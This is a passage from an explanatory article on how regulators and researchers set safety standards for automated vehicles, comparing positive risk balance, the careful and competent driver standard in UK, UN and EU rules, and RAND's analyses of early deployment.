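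The human baseline in this comparison is therefore software. If the driver model brakes later than real people do, the automated system gets credit for preventing crashes that would never have happened. The BMW group accepts that driver models need to become more realistic. The engineers also have to assume what share of the human-driven cars have automatic emergency braking. L3Pilot, a European research project, assumed 7.5%. A higher share would have made the human baseline safer and the benefit of automation smaller.

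The simulations cover both how often a dangerous situation arises and how often it ends in a crash. In the BMW example, the system had 57.3% fewer crashes than the model driver when another car cut in, and 11.5% fewer when passing a motorway entrance. However, cut-ins became more frequent because the system keeps a larger gap that other drivers can move into. If, hypothetically, they became 20% more frequent, crashes from cut-ins would still fall by about 49%, since 1.2 × 0.427 is about 0.51. This assumes the additional cut-ins are no more dangerous than the usual ones, which the engineers did not check.

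The system did worse than the model driver when it braked to a stop without the driver taking over. It did no better, or slightly worse, when it approached the end of a traffic jam or met a pedestrian on the carriageway, though the collisions with pedestrians were less severe. After weighting the results by how common each type of conflict is in national accident statistics, the engineers calculated 31.8% fewer crashes overall and presumed that the risk balance would be positive.

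For crashes, that is a reasonable conclusion. A 31.8% fall lengthens the average distance between crashes by about 47%, and if fatal crashes fell in proportion, the system would easily exceed the 20% margin the group had put on its target for fatal collisions. But fatal crashes might not fall in proportion, because the system was no better at avoiding driving into the back of a stationary queue at speed, which is among the worst motorway crashes. Op den Camp and de Gelder include the severity of crashes in the sum for each situation. The BMW engineers say they could also break their result down by severity, but they give only the total.

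After launch, the evidence comes from data recorders in the cars, which log crashes, technical faults and dangerous situations for investigators to examine. Because serious crashes are rare, the engineers use near-misses as a stand-in for years, though they acknowledge that nobody fully knows how near-misses relate to crashes. They also need equally good crash data for ordinary cars to compare the system with human drivers. If monitoring reveals a problem, a manufacturer can act before the statistics are conclusive. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* suggests temporarily switching the system off on certain stretches of road.

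### Positive risk balance and unreasonable risk

ISO's 2020 report set two goals, a positive risk balance and the absence of unreasonable risk. Achieving the first does not necessarily achieve the second, though people often assume it does. ISO 26262, the automotive standard on malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, defines unreasonable risk in terms of "valid societal moral concepts" and does not mention human drivers or total harm in that definition.

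Francesca Favaro, who leads the safety best practices team at the robotaxi company Waymo, treats the comparison with human drivers as part of a larger judgement. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favaro (2023) starts from the absence of unreasonable risk and cites experts who argue that no single number can express the safety of such a complex system. A computer never drives drunk, distracted or angry, but the developer must weigh these gains against the new risks of automation. Favaro sorts the sources of hazard into the system's architecture, its behaviour on the road and the operation of the fleet. Examples would be a computer without a backup, a tendency to pass cyclists too closely and a slow response to stranded cars. A good overall safety figure could hide any of these problems, so the safety case has to address each source.

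Favaro also describes safety as developing over time. It emerges during design, then becomes an acceptable prediction or observation, and afterwards a matter of growing confidence. When people argue about whether a company "has" a positive risk balance, it is easy to overlook that the balance can be either a prediction or an observation. A company can make a careful prediction that proves wrong, or have good results so far without any sound reason to expect them to continue. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues apply similar thinking to the approval of each new release. They propose criteria for assessing the remaining risk, and add that a company needs appropriate safety management to use them.

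Koopman and Widen (2024) complain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that public messaging is less careful. They write that Waymo and its competitor Cruise mainly promoted a positive risk balance when presenting their safety to the public, and that such discussions often presume such a balance is enough to rule out unreasonable risk.

An automated system can have a positive risk balance and still pose an unreasonable risk. In an invented case, human drivers in a city injure 100 people a year, and an automated fleet doing the same driving would injure 60. The manufacturer discovers that five of the 60 injuries would come from a software fault that makes cars turn too close to pedestrians, and that its engineers could repair the fault in a week. The balance is positive with or without the repair, but leaving the fault in place would be unreasonable because it would injure five people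 a year and is easy to repair.

Koopman and Widen report that NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, looks for a specific defect behind a pattern of losses and has not historically considered a vehicle's net risk balance. For example, one recall concerned a driving automation system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, and nobody had to show that the system crashed more often than human drivers.

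The positive balance still matters when choosing the remedy. Grounding the invented fleet for the week the repair takes would return the driving to people and cause about 0.8 additional injuries, while letting it run with the fault would cause about 0.1. The manufacturer should repair the cars quickly but keep them on the road in the meantime.

The opposite case can arise because carmakers, according to Koopman and Widen, tend to examine each hazard separately and consider the vehicle safe if none poses an unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to calculate the total. Suppose a car has 400 hazards, each causing 0.03 crashes per million kilometres, and the company's limit for a single hazard is 0.05. Every hazard passes, but together they cause 12 crashes per million kilometres, on roads where human drivers have 10. The balance is negative, yet engineers have no defect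 to repair and regulators have none to justify a recall. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends that developers add up the risks.

One could object that a car that crashes more often than human drivers is an unreasonable risk in itself, whatever the analysis of single hazards shows. This seems right for a robotaxi that replaces ordinary drivers, and it would make a positive risk balance one of the conditions for the absence of unreasonable risk. However, society accepts that newly licensed drivers crash more often than average, because they need to drive to gain experience. A robotaxi company could argue the same for its early fleet, though it can do much more of the practice in simulation and with a trained driver ready to brake than a teenager can.

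## The careful and competent driver in British and United Nations rules

The German ethics commission compared automated cars with human driving in general, which includes driving by people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. British and United Nations rules now use a stricter baseline, a careful and competent human driver. An automated car can do better than the average of all drivers because it doesn't get drunk or tired, even if it handles junctions worse than an attentive person would.

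Lawmakers arrived at this standard gradually. Nolte and colleagues point out that Germany's 2022 decree contains two different comparisons: a car must not endanger people significantly beyond the general risk of local traffic, and tests must show that it is safer than cars driven by people. Neither provision compares the car specifically with good drivers.

Britain's two law reform bodies, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, spent four years reviewing the law on automated vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes the three possible safety standards they consulted on: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a crash through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed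 beyond that. The commissions recommended in 2022 that ministers publish a standard, and the government proposed the competent and careful driver. In the government's own consultation, 56% of respondents favoured that standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher one and others because they doubted that the vehicles could meet it.

### The two limbs of section 2(2)

Section 2(2) of the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) requires the transport secretary to draw up safety principles with two aims. One is that authorised vehicles achieve safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". The other is that road safety in Great Britain is "better as a result of the use of authorised automated vehicles" than it would otherwise be. The first aim compares the vehicle with a particular kind of driver, and the second amounts to a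 positive risk balance for the whole country.

A vehicle can satisfy either limb and fail the other. Suppose that drivers as a whole cause 10 serious injuries per 100 million kilometres, and careful and competent drivers cause 6. An automated car that causes 8 would make the roads safer if it replaced ordinary drivers, but it would fail the careful-driver limb. Keeping it off the road would then result in two more serious injuries for every 100 million kilometres it could have driven.

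A car that causes only 5 serious injuries per 100 million kilometres easily meets the careful-driver requirement. If such cars replace 100 million kilometres of ordinary driving, serious injuries fall from 10 to 5. But Koopman warns that cheap rides may also lead people to travel more. If the new cars drove 220 million kilometres while replacing only 100 million kilometres of ordinary driving, they would cause 11 serious injuries where people had caused 10, making road safety worse even though each car drove well.

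Other drivers' reactions could have the same effect. One respondent to the government's 2025 call for evidence suggested that people might drive more aggressively around an automated vehicle that seemed too cautious. Any resulting crashes would count under the road-safety limb even if they did not involve the automated vehicle.

The road-safety limb also becomes harder to meet as ordinary traffic becomes safer. The government wants to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on British roads by 65% by 2035, compared with 2022 to 2024. If it succeeds, an automated car that improves road safety today could worsen it in 2035 unless the manufacturer keeps improving the car. Safer road layouts would help automated cars too, but better human driving would not reduce the crashes that automated cars cause.

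Neither aim is strictly a test for an individual vehicle. The transport secretary must frame the principles "with a view to securing" both aims, and then have particular regard to the principles when deciding whether a vehicle can travel to an "acceptably safe standard", which leaves considerable discretion. The vehicle must also have an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law, and after authorisation a single traffic infraction gives the transport secretary grounds to suspend or withdraw permission. Nolte and colleagues found that the Act accepts some remaining risk more clearly than the German, European and earlier United Nations rules do, though it defines neither safety nor risk.

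### A model driver for a car cutting in

Engineers need a more exact description of a careful and competent driver than the Act provides. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body that writes common vehicle rules, had already defined one numerically. Its Regulation No. 157 of 2020 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads, and requires that they not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Guidance attached to the regulation uses a model of a competent and careful driver to decide which collisions are preventable.

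When another car cuts in, the model driver does not react until that car is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, because cars normally wander a little within their lanes. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. Over the next 0.6 seconds the braking builds up to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. In the model, a cut-in is dangerous if the cars would collide within two seconds at their current speeds.

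Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 kilometres per hour when a car travelling at 40 moves into its lane. The gap closes at about 5.6 metres per second. The table shows how much of the gap the model driver would use.

| Stage | Time | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the risk | 0.40 s | 2.2 m |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 4.2 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.60 s | 2.9 m |
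| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.43 s | 0.7 m |
| Total | 2.18 s | 10.0 m |

If the gap is 11 metres when the model driver first notices the other car, the model driver avoids it with a metre to spare. A crash in that situation is therefore preventable, and a system that crashes there fails the comparison. If the gap is 8 metres, the model driver hits the other car with a speed difference of about 18 kilometres per hour. That crash counts as unpreventable, so a system that also crashes does not fail the comparison.

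A computer that took half a second to start braking would need a gap of about 6.4 metres. It could avoid many crashes classed as unpreventable under the model, and Nolte and colleagues note that the regulation acknowledges this possibility for some of them. Another clause requires the system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid. The model driver is therefore a minimum standard, and manufacturers shouldn't treat it as the best a machine can do.

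Small changes in the assumptions can change the result. If the model driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the risk instead of 0.4, they would need 11.1 metres, and the crash at 11 metres would become unpreventable. A slower human baseline therefore makes the standard easier for the machine to meet. The 0.4-second value came from a driving simulator in Japan and may not describe careful drivers in Britain or Brazil.

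The model also captures competence better than care. A careful driver who sees a car catching up with a slow lorry in the next lane may ease off early, expecting the car to pull out. The model driver starts to react only once the car is drifting across. Two drivers with identical reflexes can have very different crash records because one leaves more room.

### The European Union's indicative fatality rate

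*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles in a predefined area, lorries on a fixed route and cars that park themselves. It explicitly requires them to anticipate hazards, such as a vehicle about to cut in or a pedestrian hidden from view.

The European definition of unreasonable risk refers only to "a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations, although Nolte and colleagues attribute to both the United Nations and the European rules a definition that refers to a "competently and carefully driven" vehicle. When setting its acceptance criteria, however, the manufacturer must take into account the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, along with crash data and the state of the art, where such information is available.

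A footnote gives an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. It is based on crash data for cars, buses, coaches and lorries in the European Union, which cover good and bad drivers alike. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it also leads to an absence of unreasonable risk.

At an average of 50 kilometres per hour, the criterion allows one death per 500 million kilometres. The American figure of one death per 74 million miles comes to about four deaths over that distance, so the European criterion is demanding by American standards. But because it counts deaths per hour, it is more lenient for slow vehicles. A shuttle averaging 20 kilometres per hour takes five times as long over a journey as a car averaging 100, so the criterion allows it five times as many deaths for the same distance.

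No authority could confirm such a rate before a vehicle goes on sale. Even with no deaths, a fleet would need about 30 million hours of operation to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below 10⁻⁷. Under the European scheme for small production runs, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 vehicles of one type per year. If 1,500 vehicles each ran for ten hours a day, they would take about five and a half years to reach 30 million hours. In practice the rate is a design target, which engineers support with simulations and tests.

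The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to parts of the draft regulation. It wanted the minimum level of safety to cover serious injuries as well as deaths, and to become stricter over time. It also wanted authorities to set the acceptable level of safety, a task the final regulation gives to manufacturers.

The European Commission has since adopted a rule for automated parking that does not depend on a human baseline. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits a car that parks itself to 30 kilometres per hour and requires it to avoid all collisions with anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path. Taken literally, this is very strict, since even a slow car cannot stop instantly for a child who runs out from behind a pillar. But a manufacturer can make the car move at walking pace where visibility is poor, with little inconvenience to anybody.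 On a motorway, driving slowly enough to rule out every collision would make the system useless, and slow cars would create other dangers.

### Britain's ten draft principles

The British government chose to describe how a good driver behaves. In June 2026 it opened a consultation on ten draft principles, under which self-driving vehicles should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
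3. anticipate and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone
7. interact safely with other road users, especially the most vulnerable
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. suit the territory where they operate

The tenth principle also describes the human baseline. If a company compares its vehicle with human drivers, its data must come from comparable places and circumstances, and must sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

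The Department for Transport gives several reasons for judging driving by behaviour. When it asked the public what careful and competent driving was, most people mentioned behaviours such as anticipating hazards, and few thought in terms of statistics. Examiners can also check a list of behaviours before a vehicle enters service, and investigators can use the same list after a crash. Britain's driving test and vehicle approval agencies have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more demanding standard for lane-keeping systems, which would compare them with a driver good enough to be admitted to driving examiner training.

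The department assumes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will become safer. This is plausible but far from certain. Newly licensed drivers have just shown an examiner the right behaviours, yet they crash more often than average. An examiner can also rely on a person to recognise an overturned lorry, even if none appears during the forty-minute test, but testers have to check whether a machine can. Simulation and track tests can cover many more situations than a road test, but only those that the testers think of.

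The department considered a numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions, and decided against it. Early British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. Collision rates differ between types of road, and some police forces have problems collecting data, which makes local comparisons unreliable. Crash statistics would also arrive too late to inform the decision to authorise a vehicle. The draft therefore adds no outcomes to the two in the Act, which the transport secretary must assess in an annual report on the vehicles' performance.

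These are good reasons not to demand crash statistics before authorisation, but weaker reasons for having no numerical target at all, because a target could apply once a fleet had driven far enough. Without one, a minister who receives disappointing figures will have to decide how bad they must be to justify action, probably under pressure from both the company and the public.

The department also rejected a standard above the careful and competent driver, even one that might have won more public support. Industry respondents said nobody had defined such a standard in a measurable way, and many of the behaviours people suggested for it were ones they also expected of any careful driver. Requirements stricter than the international rules could also delay the vehicles and the safety benefits the government expects from them.

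The wording on groups of road users is looser than the department's explanation of it. The department states in the consultation document that better road safety should not come at the expense of any group. But the sixth principle rules out only a "disproportionate increase in risk" to a group, and the draft doesn't explain what counts as disproportionate. If passenger deaths halved while pedestrian deaths rose by a sixth, a company could argue that the increase was proportionate to the benefit. Bonnefon and colleagues' recommendation to the European Commission would not have allowed any increase.

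The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament that the government would present the final statement in 2027, subject to the responses. The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses approve the statement.

### The United Nations rules of June 2026

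While Britain was consulting, the World Forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the supporters.

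*UN automated driving regulation*, by the law firm Shoosmiths, explains that the rules require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and to create no unreasonable risk for its occupants or other road users. In Regulation No. 157 these two requirements were almost the same, because the regulation defined unreasonable risk by comparison with a careful driver.

Having both a careful-driver standard and a requirement to avoid unreasonable risk is useful because some dangers have no human equivalent. For example, a faulty software update can introduce the same error into ten thousand cars overnight. Comparing the system with a careful driver gives little guidance on how thoroughly to test an update, but the unreasonable-risk requirement does apply to it. The careful driver provides a minimum standard for the fleet as a whole.

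The forum, which is hosted by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), set no crash rate. According to the session reports published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on safety management, monitoring in service and the safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes general wording from the draft technical regulation, such as that a system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The manufacturer therefore has to work out what a competent and careful driver would do and defend its answer to the authority.

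Britain proposed guidance on how to do this in May 2026. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises the proposal, under which manufacturers should explain how they apply the standard and take account of national differences. They could use either a reference driver, like the model in Regulation No. 157, or a set of behaviours, like the British principles.

Each approach can miss faults that the other would reveal. In the cut-in example, a car that follows too closely might still match the reference driver because it brakes quickly, but an examiner with a list of behaviours would object to the short gap. The same examiner might not notice that another car, which keeps a proper distance, begins braking a third of a second too late. A simulation against the reference driver would show the delay.

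By July, the drafting group had expanded the proposal. According to UNECE, the revised text does not presume that either approach is better, lets manufacturers combine them, and calls for care in selecting and interpreting data on human drivers. This flexibility suits companies with different kinds of evidence, but it also lets a company choose whichever approach makes its vehicle look better. An authority could reduce that risk by asking for both approaches when it has doubts.

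The guidance is not yet final. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a plan to submit it to the World Forum in November 2026 for adoption in March 2027. The site also lists a British paper from 30 September that identifies requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no specific assessment provisions. A second phase of work, beginning in The Hague in December 2026, is due to produce draft amendments by January 2029.

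Countries will also differ in how they use the rules. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to begin a national process for adopting all or part of a technical regulation, and to give written notice if it concludes that it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy this regulation into its own rules. American law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, which is hard to reconcile with a standard that each manufacturer interprets for itself.

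### A driver nobody has measured

A common objection to all these rules is that the careful and competent driver does not exist, or at least that nobody can measure one. Police records show how many crashes involved drunk or distracted people. But calculating a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers also requires knowing how far they drove, and officials do not record that distance.

The missing figure, the share of distance driven by impaired or distracted drivers, can change the result. Suppose again that human drivers cause 10 serious injuries per 100 million kilometres, and that impaired or distracted drivers cause 4 of them. If those drivers account for 5% of the distance, the other drivers cause 6 injuries in 95 million kilometres, or about 6.3 per 100 million. If they account for 25%, the rate for the other drivers is 8 per 100 million. An automated car that causes 7 per 100 million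 would do less harm than the other drivers only in the second case.

Drivers don't divide into careful and careless people, since almost everyone has bad days. If a statistician removed every driver who had ever caused a crash, the remaining drivers would have caused none, but only because of how they were selected. A reference driver avoids this problem because it is explicitly hypothetical, though someone still has to choose its reaction time. The Department for Transport notes that one company already compares its system with an "ideal human driver" who never becomes distracted or tired.

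Defenders of the standard reply that courts have applied it for decades without needing to know how often careful drivers crash. Under Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, and one element of dangerous driving is that it falls far below that standard. Magistrates and juries judge the driving from witnesses, video and the Highway Code.

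Courts have also applied a similar standard to people who could not meet it. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held that a learner driver owed the same standard of care as a competent and experienced one. The case makes it harder for a robotaxi company to argue that its early fleet should be given allowances because it is still learning.

The reply shows the standard is meaningful, but it doesn't solve the problem of authorisation. A court judges one piece of driving after the event, whereas a licensing authority has to judge millions of future journeys. Developers also need to know in advance what the law expects of them. Nolte and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in Germany. Courts there often decide how the general duty of care in traffic applies to a particular situation, so developers face a legal risk when they design a system.

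Even good drivers occasionally drive carelessly, and a court can find them at fault without concluding that they should never drive again. A large automated fleet will also make mistakes that a careful driver would have avoided in the same situation. If one such mistake meant failing the standard, no fleet could pass for long, so an authority has to decide how many mistakes per million kilometres are acceptable and how serious they may be. The transport secretary will make that decision in Britain, with annual performance figures but no agreed rate for careful drivers to compare them with.

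## RAND's case for deploying cars slightly safer than people

One reason the British government gave for not setting a numerical target was that early fleets would be too small for their crash figures to mean much. The RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) had already calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to prove that they are as safe as people. A year later, *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) estimated how many lives the United States would lose by waiting for nearly perfect cars. Together, the two RAND studies make a case for letting people use automated cars once they are moderately safer than human drivers, even though test driving can't prove that they are.

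### Proving safety by driving

In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. Call this rate F, in deaths per mile. A car with that fatality rate has a chance of 1 − F of completing one mile without a death, and a chance of (1 − F)ⁿ of completing n miles. To conclude with confidence C that a fleet's rate is no higher than F, we need a run so long that a fleet with rate F would complete it without a death only 1 − C of the time:

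(1 − F)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F). When F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so

n ≈ −ln(1 − C) / F

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.00, and dividing that by 0.0000000109 gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the time of the study.

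This is the shortest possible test because it allows no deaths. One fatal crash would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Most fleets that are only slightly safer than human drivers would also fail the test. A fleet 20% safer should have about 2.4 deaths in 275 million miles, so its chance of having none is only 9%.

A fairer test allows deaths and asks whether there are clearly fewer than human drivers would cause. If H is the human rate and λ the fleet's true rate, the distance is

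n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The 1.645 limits the risk of passing a fleet that is no safer than people to 5%. The 0.842 gives a fleet that really has the lower rate an 80% chance of passing. For a fleet 20% safer than people, the required distance is about 11 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the fleet about 99. A count of 99 typically varies by about 10 through chance, so a gap of 25 is large enough to detect. In a tenth of that distance, the counts would be about 12 and 10, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

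The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, so halving the improvement more than quadruples the distance required. In the table, the 5% and 20% results are Kalra and Paddock's, and the 10% result comes from the same formula. The 75% row uses an exact calculation because the formula is unreliable when so few deaths are expected.

| True improvement on human drivers | Chance of no deaths in 275 million miles | Miles needed to show the improvement |
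|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 215 billion |
| 10% | 7% | 51 billion |
| 20% | 9% | 11 billion |
| 75% | 47% | 0.6 billion |

Improvements in more common events take less driving to detect. Kalra and Paddock found that a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles to show up in reported injuries and 65 million in reported crashes. But they treated the human rate as known exactly, and by one estimate they cite, 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported. The human rate also changes. When they wrote, it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and they thought safer vehicles might lower it further, but by 2024 it had risen to 1.20.

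Grazebrook (2016), an Airbus engineer, asked in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on a system-safety mailing list, whether realistic road tests put the public at any less risk than a well-monitored, gradual deployment. Tests do carry less risk if a trained driver sits ready to brake. But 51 billion miles is roughly what four million ordinary cars drive in a year, so a test on that scale would effectively be a deployment.

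### The cost of waiting

*The Enemy of Good* compares three policies. One allows consumers to use automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, while the others wait for 75% or 90%. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list what the user of their model has to supply:

- how fast driving would grow without automated cars, and how the safety of ordinary cars would change
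- when automated cars arrive, how quickly they spread and how much extra travel they cause
- how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade old ones

The model then estimates yearly deaths with and without automated cars. It does not predict how fast the technology will improve or spread.

The researchers ran 500 combinations of these assumptions. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017), which quotes the report at length, the 10% policy saved more lives in nearly all conditions over the short term (about 15 years) and in all conditions over the long term (about 30 years). In its press release, RAND put the gain at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. The report gives higher figures, with short-term savings that can reach hundreds of thousands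 of lives and long-term savings that often exceed half a million.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) works through two of the futures.

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than people | nearly perfect |
| Cars do 80% of all driving | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

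In the early future the cars become about 90% safer than people by 2035, five years before the late ones even go on sale.

A rough calculation shows why the early policy saves more lives. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If automated cars did 1% of the driving and were 10% safer than people, they would save about 37 lives a year. If they did 80% of it and were 90% safer, they would save more than 26,000. Postponing the launch by a year delays all of these savings by a year, so by 2070 the country has lost a year of large savings rather than a year of small ones. The difference between RAND's two futures, 520,000 lives over a 20-year delay, also comes to 26,000 a year. The safety of the first cars has little direct effect on these totals, which depend mainly on how soon very safe cars do most of the driving.

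RAND's conclusion was more cautious than these numbers or Koopman and Widen's account suggest. The researchers wrote that a threshold just above the average driver might be too permissive given what the public expects of machines, and they thought a middle ground might save the most lives. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours light regulation, warned that NHTSA's proposed policy could increase total road deaths by slowing the technology down. In *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (Mozes, 2017), Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association called the RAND analysis "deeply speculative", partly because there was no agreed way to compare automated cars with human drivers.

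Martin's complaint is serious because RAND's two studies are hard to reconcile. The 10% threshold saves the most lives in the model, but nobody can check it before launch. A regulator would need about 51 billion miles of driving to confirm that a car meets it, compared with well under a billion for the 75% threshold (see the first table). Koopman and Wagner point out that Kalra and Groves assumed everyone knows exactly how safe the cars are when they go on sale. In reality, a regulator who means to license a car 10% safer than people may license one that is 20% more dangerous. That mistake kills few people while the fleet is small, but RAND's policy allows sales to grow as fast as buyers want.

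A low threshold could also weaken the incentive to make cars safer. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had already acknowledged that manufacturers might make their cars only as safe as the rule requires.

### Whether early deployment speeds improvement

The model's results depend heavily on how cars improve. RAND's researchers argued that the software learns mainly from driving in varied conditions, and that test fleets were too small to do enough of it. They found that waiting could do about as well as early deployment if cars improved quickly without wide use, but they considered that implausible.

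Waymo has since come close to doing it. In *Safety metrics and autonomous vehicle deployment*, Goswami (2026) reports that the company has nearly 4,000 cars in 11 metropolitan areas. He also cites an insurance-industry study that found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, though on a limited range of roads. The fleet is a tiny share of American traffic, so a company can evidently develop a much safer car without first selling millions of slightly safer ones.

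RAND was right that the cars would learn on public roads and that this would take a long time. Google, whose project became Waymo, was already testing in 2009. Waymo's record also doesn't show that waiting was the better policy. If a car 10% safer than people had been on sale in 2020, it might have prevented many of its buyers' crashes, but nobody had shown that such a car existed.

The time needed to drive enough miles to demonstrate safety, which *Driving to Safety* identified as an obstacle, has also shrunk, but it is still long for modest improvements. On Kalra and Paddock's assumption of constant driving at 25 miles per hour, 4,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in under four months. It would still take them about 13 years to show a 20% reduction in deaths, and 58 years to show 10%.

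### The Uber death and public trust

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. It was the first time a self-driving vehicle had killed a pedestrian. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Deployment*, federal investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture" at Uber and gaps in state and federal regulation.

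The crash doesn't count against RAND's threshold, because nobody had shown that Uber's car was safer than a human driver. It is better evidence about public trust. A few months earlier, Kalra had warned that a backlash against a crash, even one involving a relatively safe car, could halt the industry and lead to the greatest loss of life of all. RAND's model has no separate input for public reaction, but a user can imitate one by slowing the cars' adoption. At 26,000 lives lost for each year of delay, a crash that set the technology back by a year would cancel out all the lives that slightly safer cars could save while there were few of them on the road.

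Uber suspended its tests after the crash, and the Congressional Research Service found that the industry's progress towards commercial service slowed. But it didn't stop, and robotaxis now carry passengers in many cities. The public tolerated one death better than Kalra feared. Under RAND's policy, though, there would be a series of deaths caused by cars that regulators had approved knowing they were only slightly safer than people, and the public might react differently to those.

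### Accepting more deaths for a while

RAND recommended deploying cars that are safer than people from the first day. A stronger claim is that a temporary rise in deaths could be worth it. In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, Kalra (2017) told a congressional subcommittee that some policymakers might accept cars less safe than the average driver if early use improved them rapidly. Kalra compared such cars to teenage drivers but did not recommend accepting them. The Irish Examiner's *Self-driving cars raise issue of AI ethics as well as road safety* sets out the same argument about driverless cars on city streets.

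Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, takes the argument furthest. In *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, he imagines a terrible car that kills one person per million miles, about 80 times the human rate. It kills 100 people in its first 100 million miles. Its mature successor kills one person per 500 million miles. When that car replaces a trillion miles of human driving a year, deaths fall from 12,500 to 2,000. If deploying the terrible car brings its successor forward by a year, it kills 100 people and saves 10,500. On these numbers, bringing the successor forward by three and a half days would save as many people as the terrible car killed.

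But this argument holds only if the recklessness is what saves the time. Templeton accepts that trained safety drivers are affordable and probably speed up development, because they record the car's mistakes. He thinks Uber was not prudent enough and Waymo was probably too cautious. If a reckless company's crashes provoke a backlash that delays the safe cars by four days, its recklessness causes more deaths than it prevents. And if nobody ever builds a car much safer than people, the first 100 people will have died for no benefit.

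Even when reckless testing saves lives overall, the people exposed to it may be worse off. If Templeton's 100 million miles all took place in one city of a million people, the cars would add about 100 in a million to each resident's risk of death, nearly doubling an ordinary American's yearly risk of dying on the road. Having the mature cars a year sooner would reduce each resident's risk by about 97 in a million. The tests would have to bring the safe cars forward by about a year to offset the risk they added, and residents who died of something else in the meantime would have borne that risk without benefiting. This is a risk transfer, a shift of harm from one group to another. The *ex ante* argument for licensing cars that lower everyone's risk can't justify these tests unless the residents gain enough later.

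The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith asked audiences about a similar dilemma, in which fewer people die but some of them would otherwise have lived. According to the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford's law school (Stanford CIS, 2013), the audiences were largely untroubled as long as more people were saved than killed. This evidence is informal and concerns an immediate net saving of lives. People may be less willing to accept 100 deaths now for lives that engineers only expect to save later.

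Koopman and Wagner reject the argument that a low standard at launch is acceptable because later updates will fix the faults. Comparing self-driving cars to teenage drivers doesn't justify a low standard either, because, as Kalra told the subcommittee, society limits the danger from young drivers with a minimum age and restrictions on learners' permits.

### Cheaper travel

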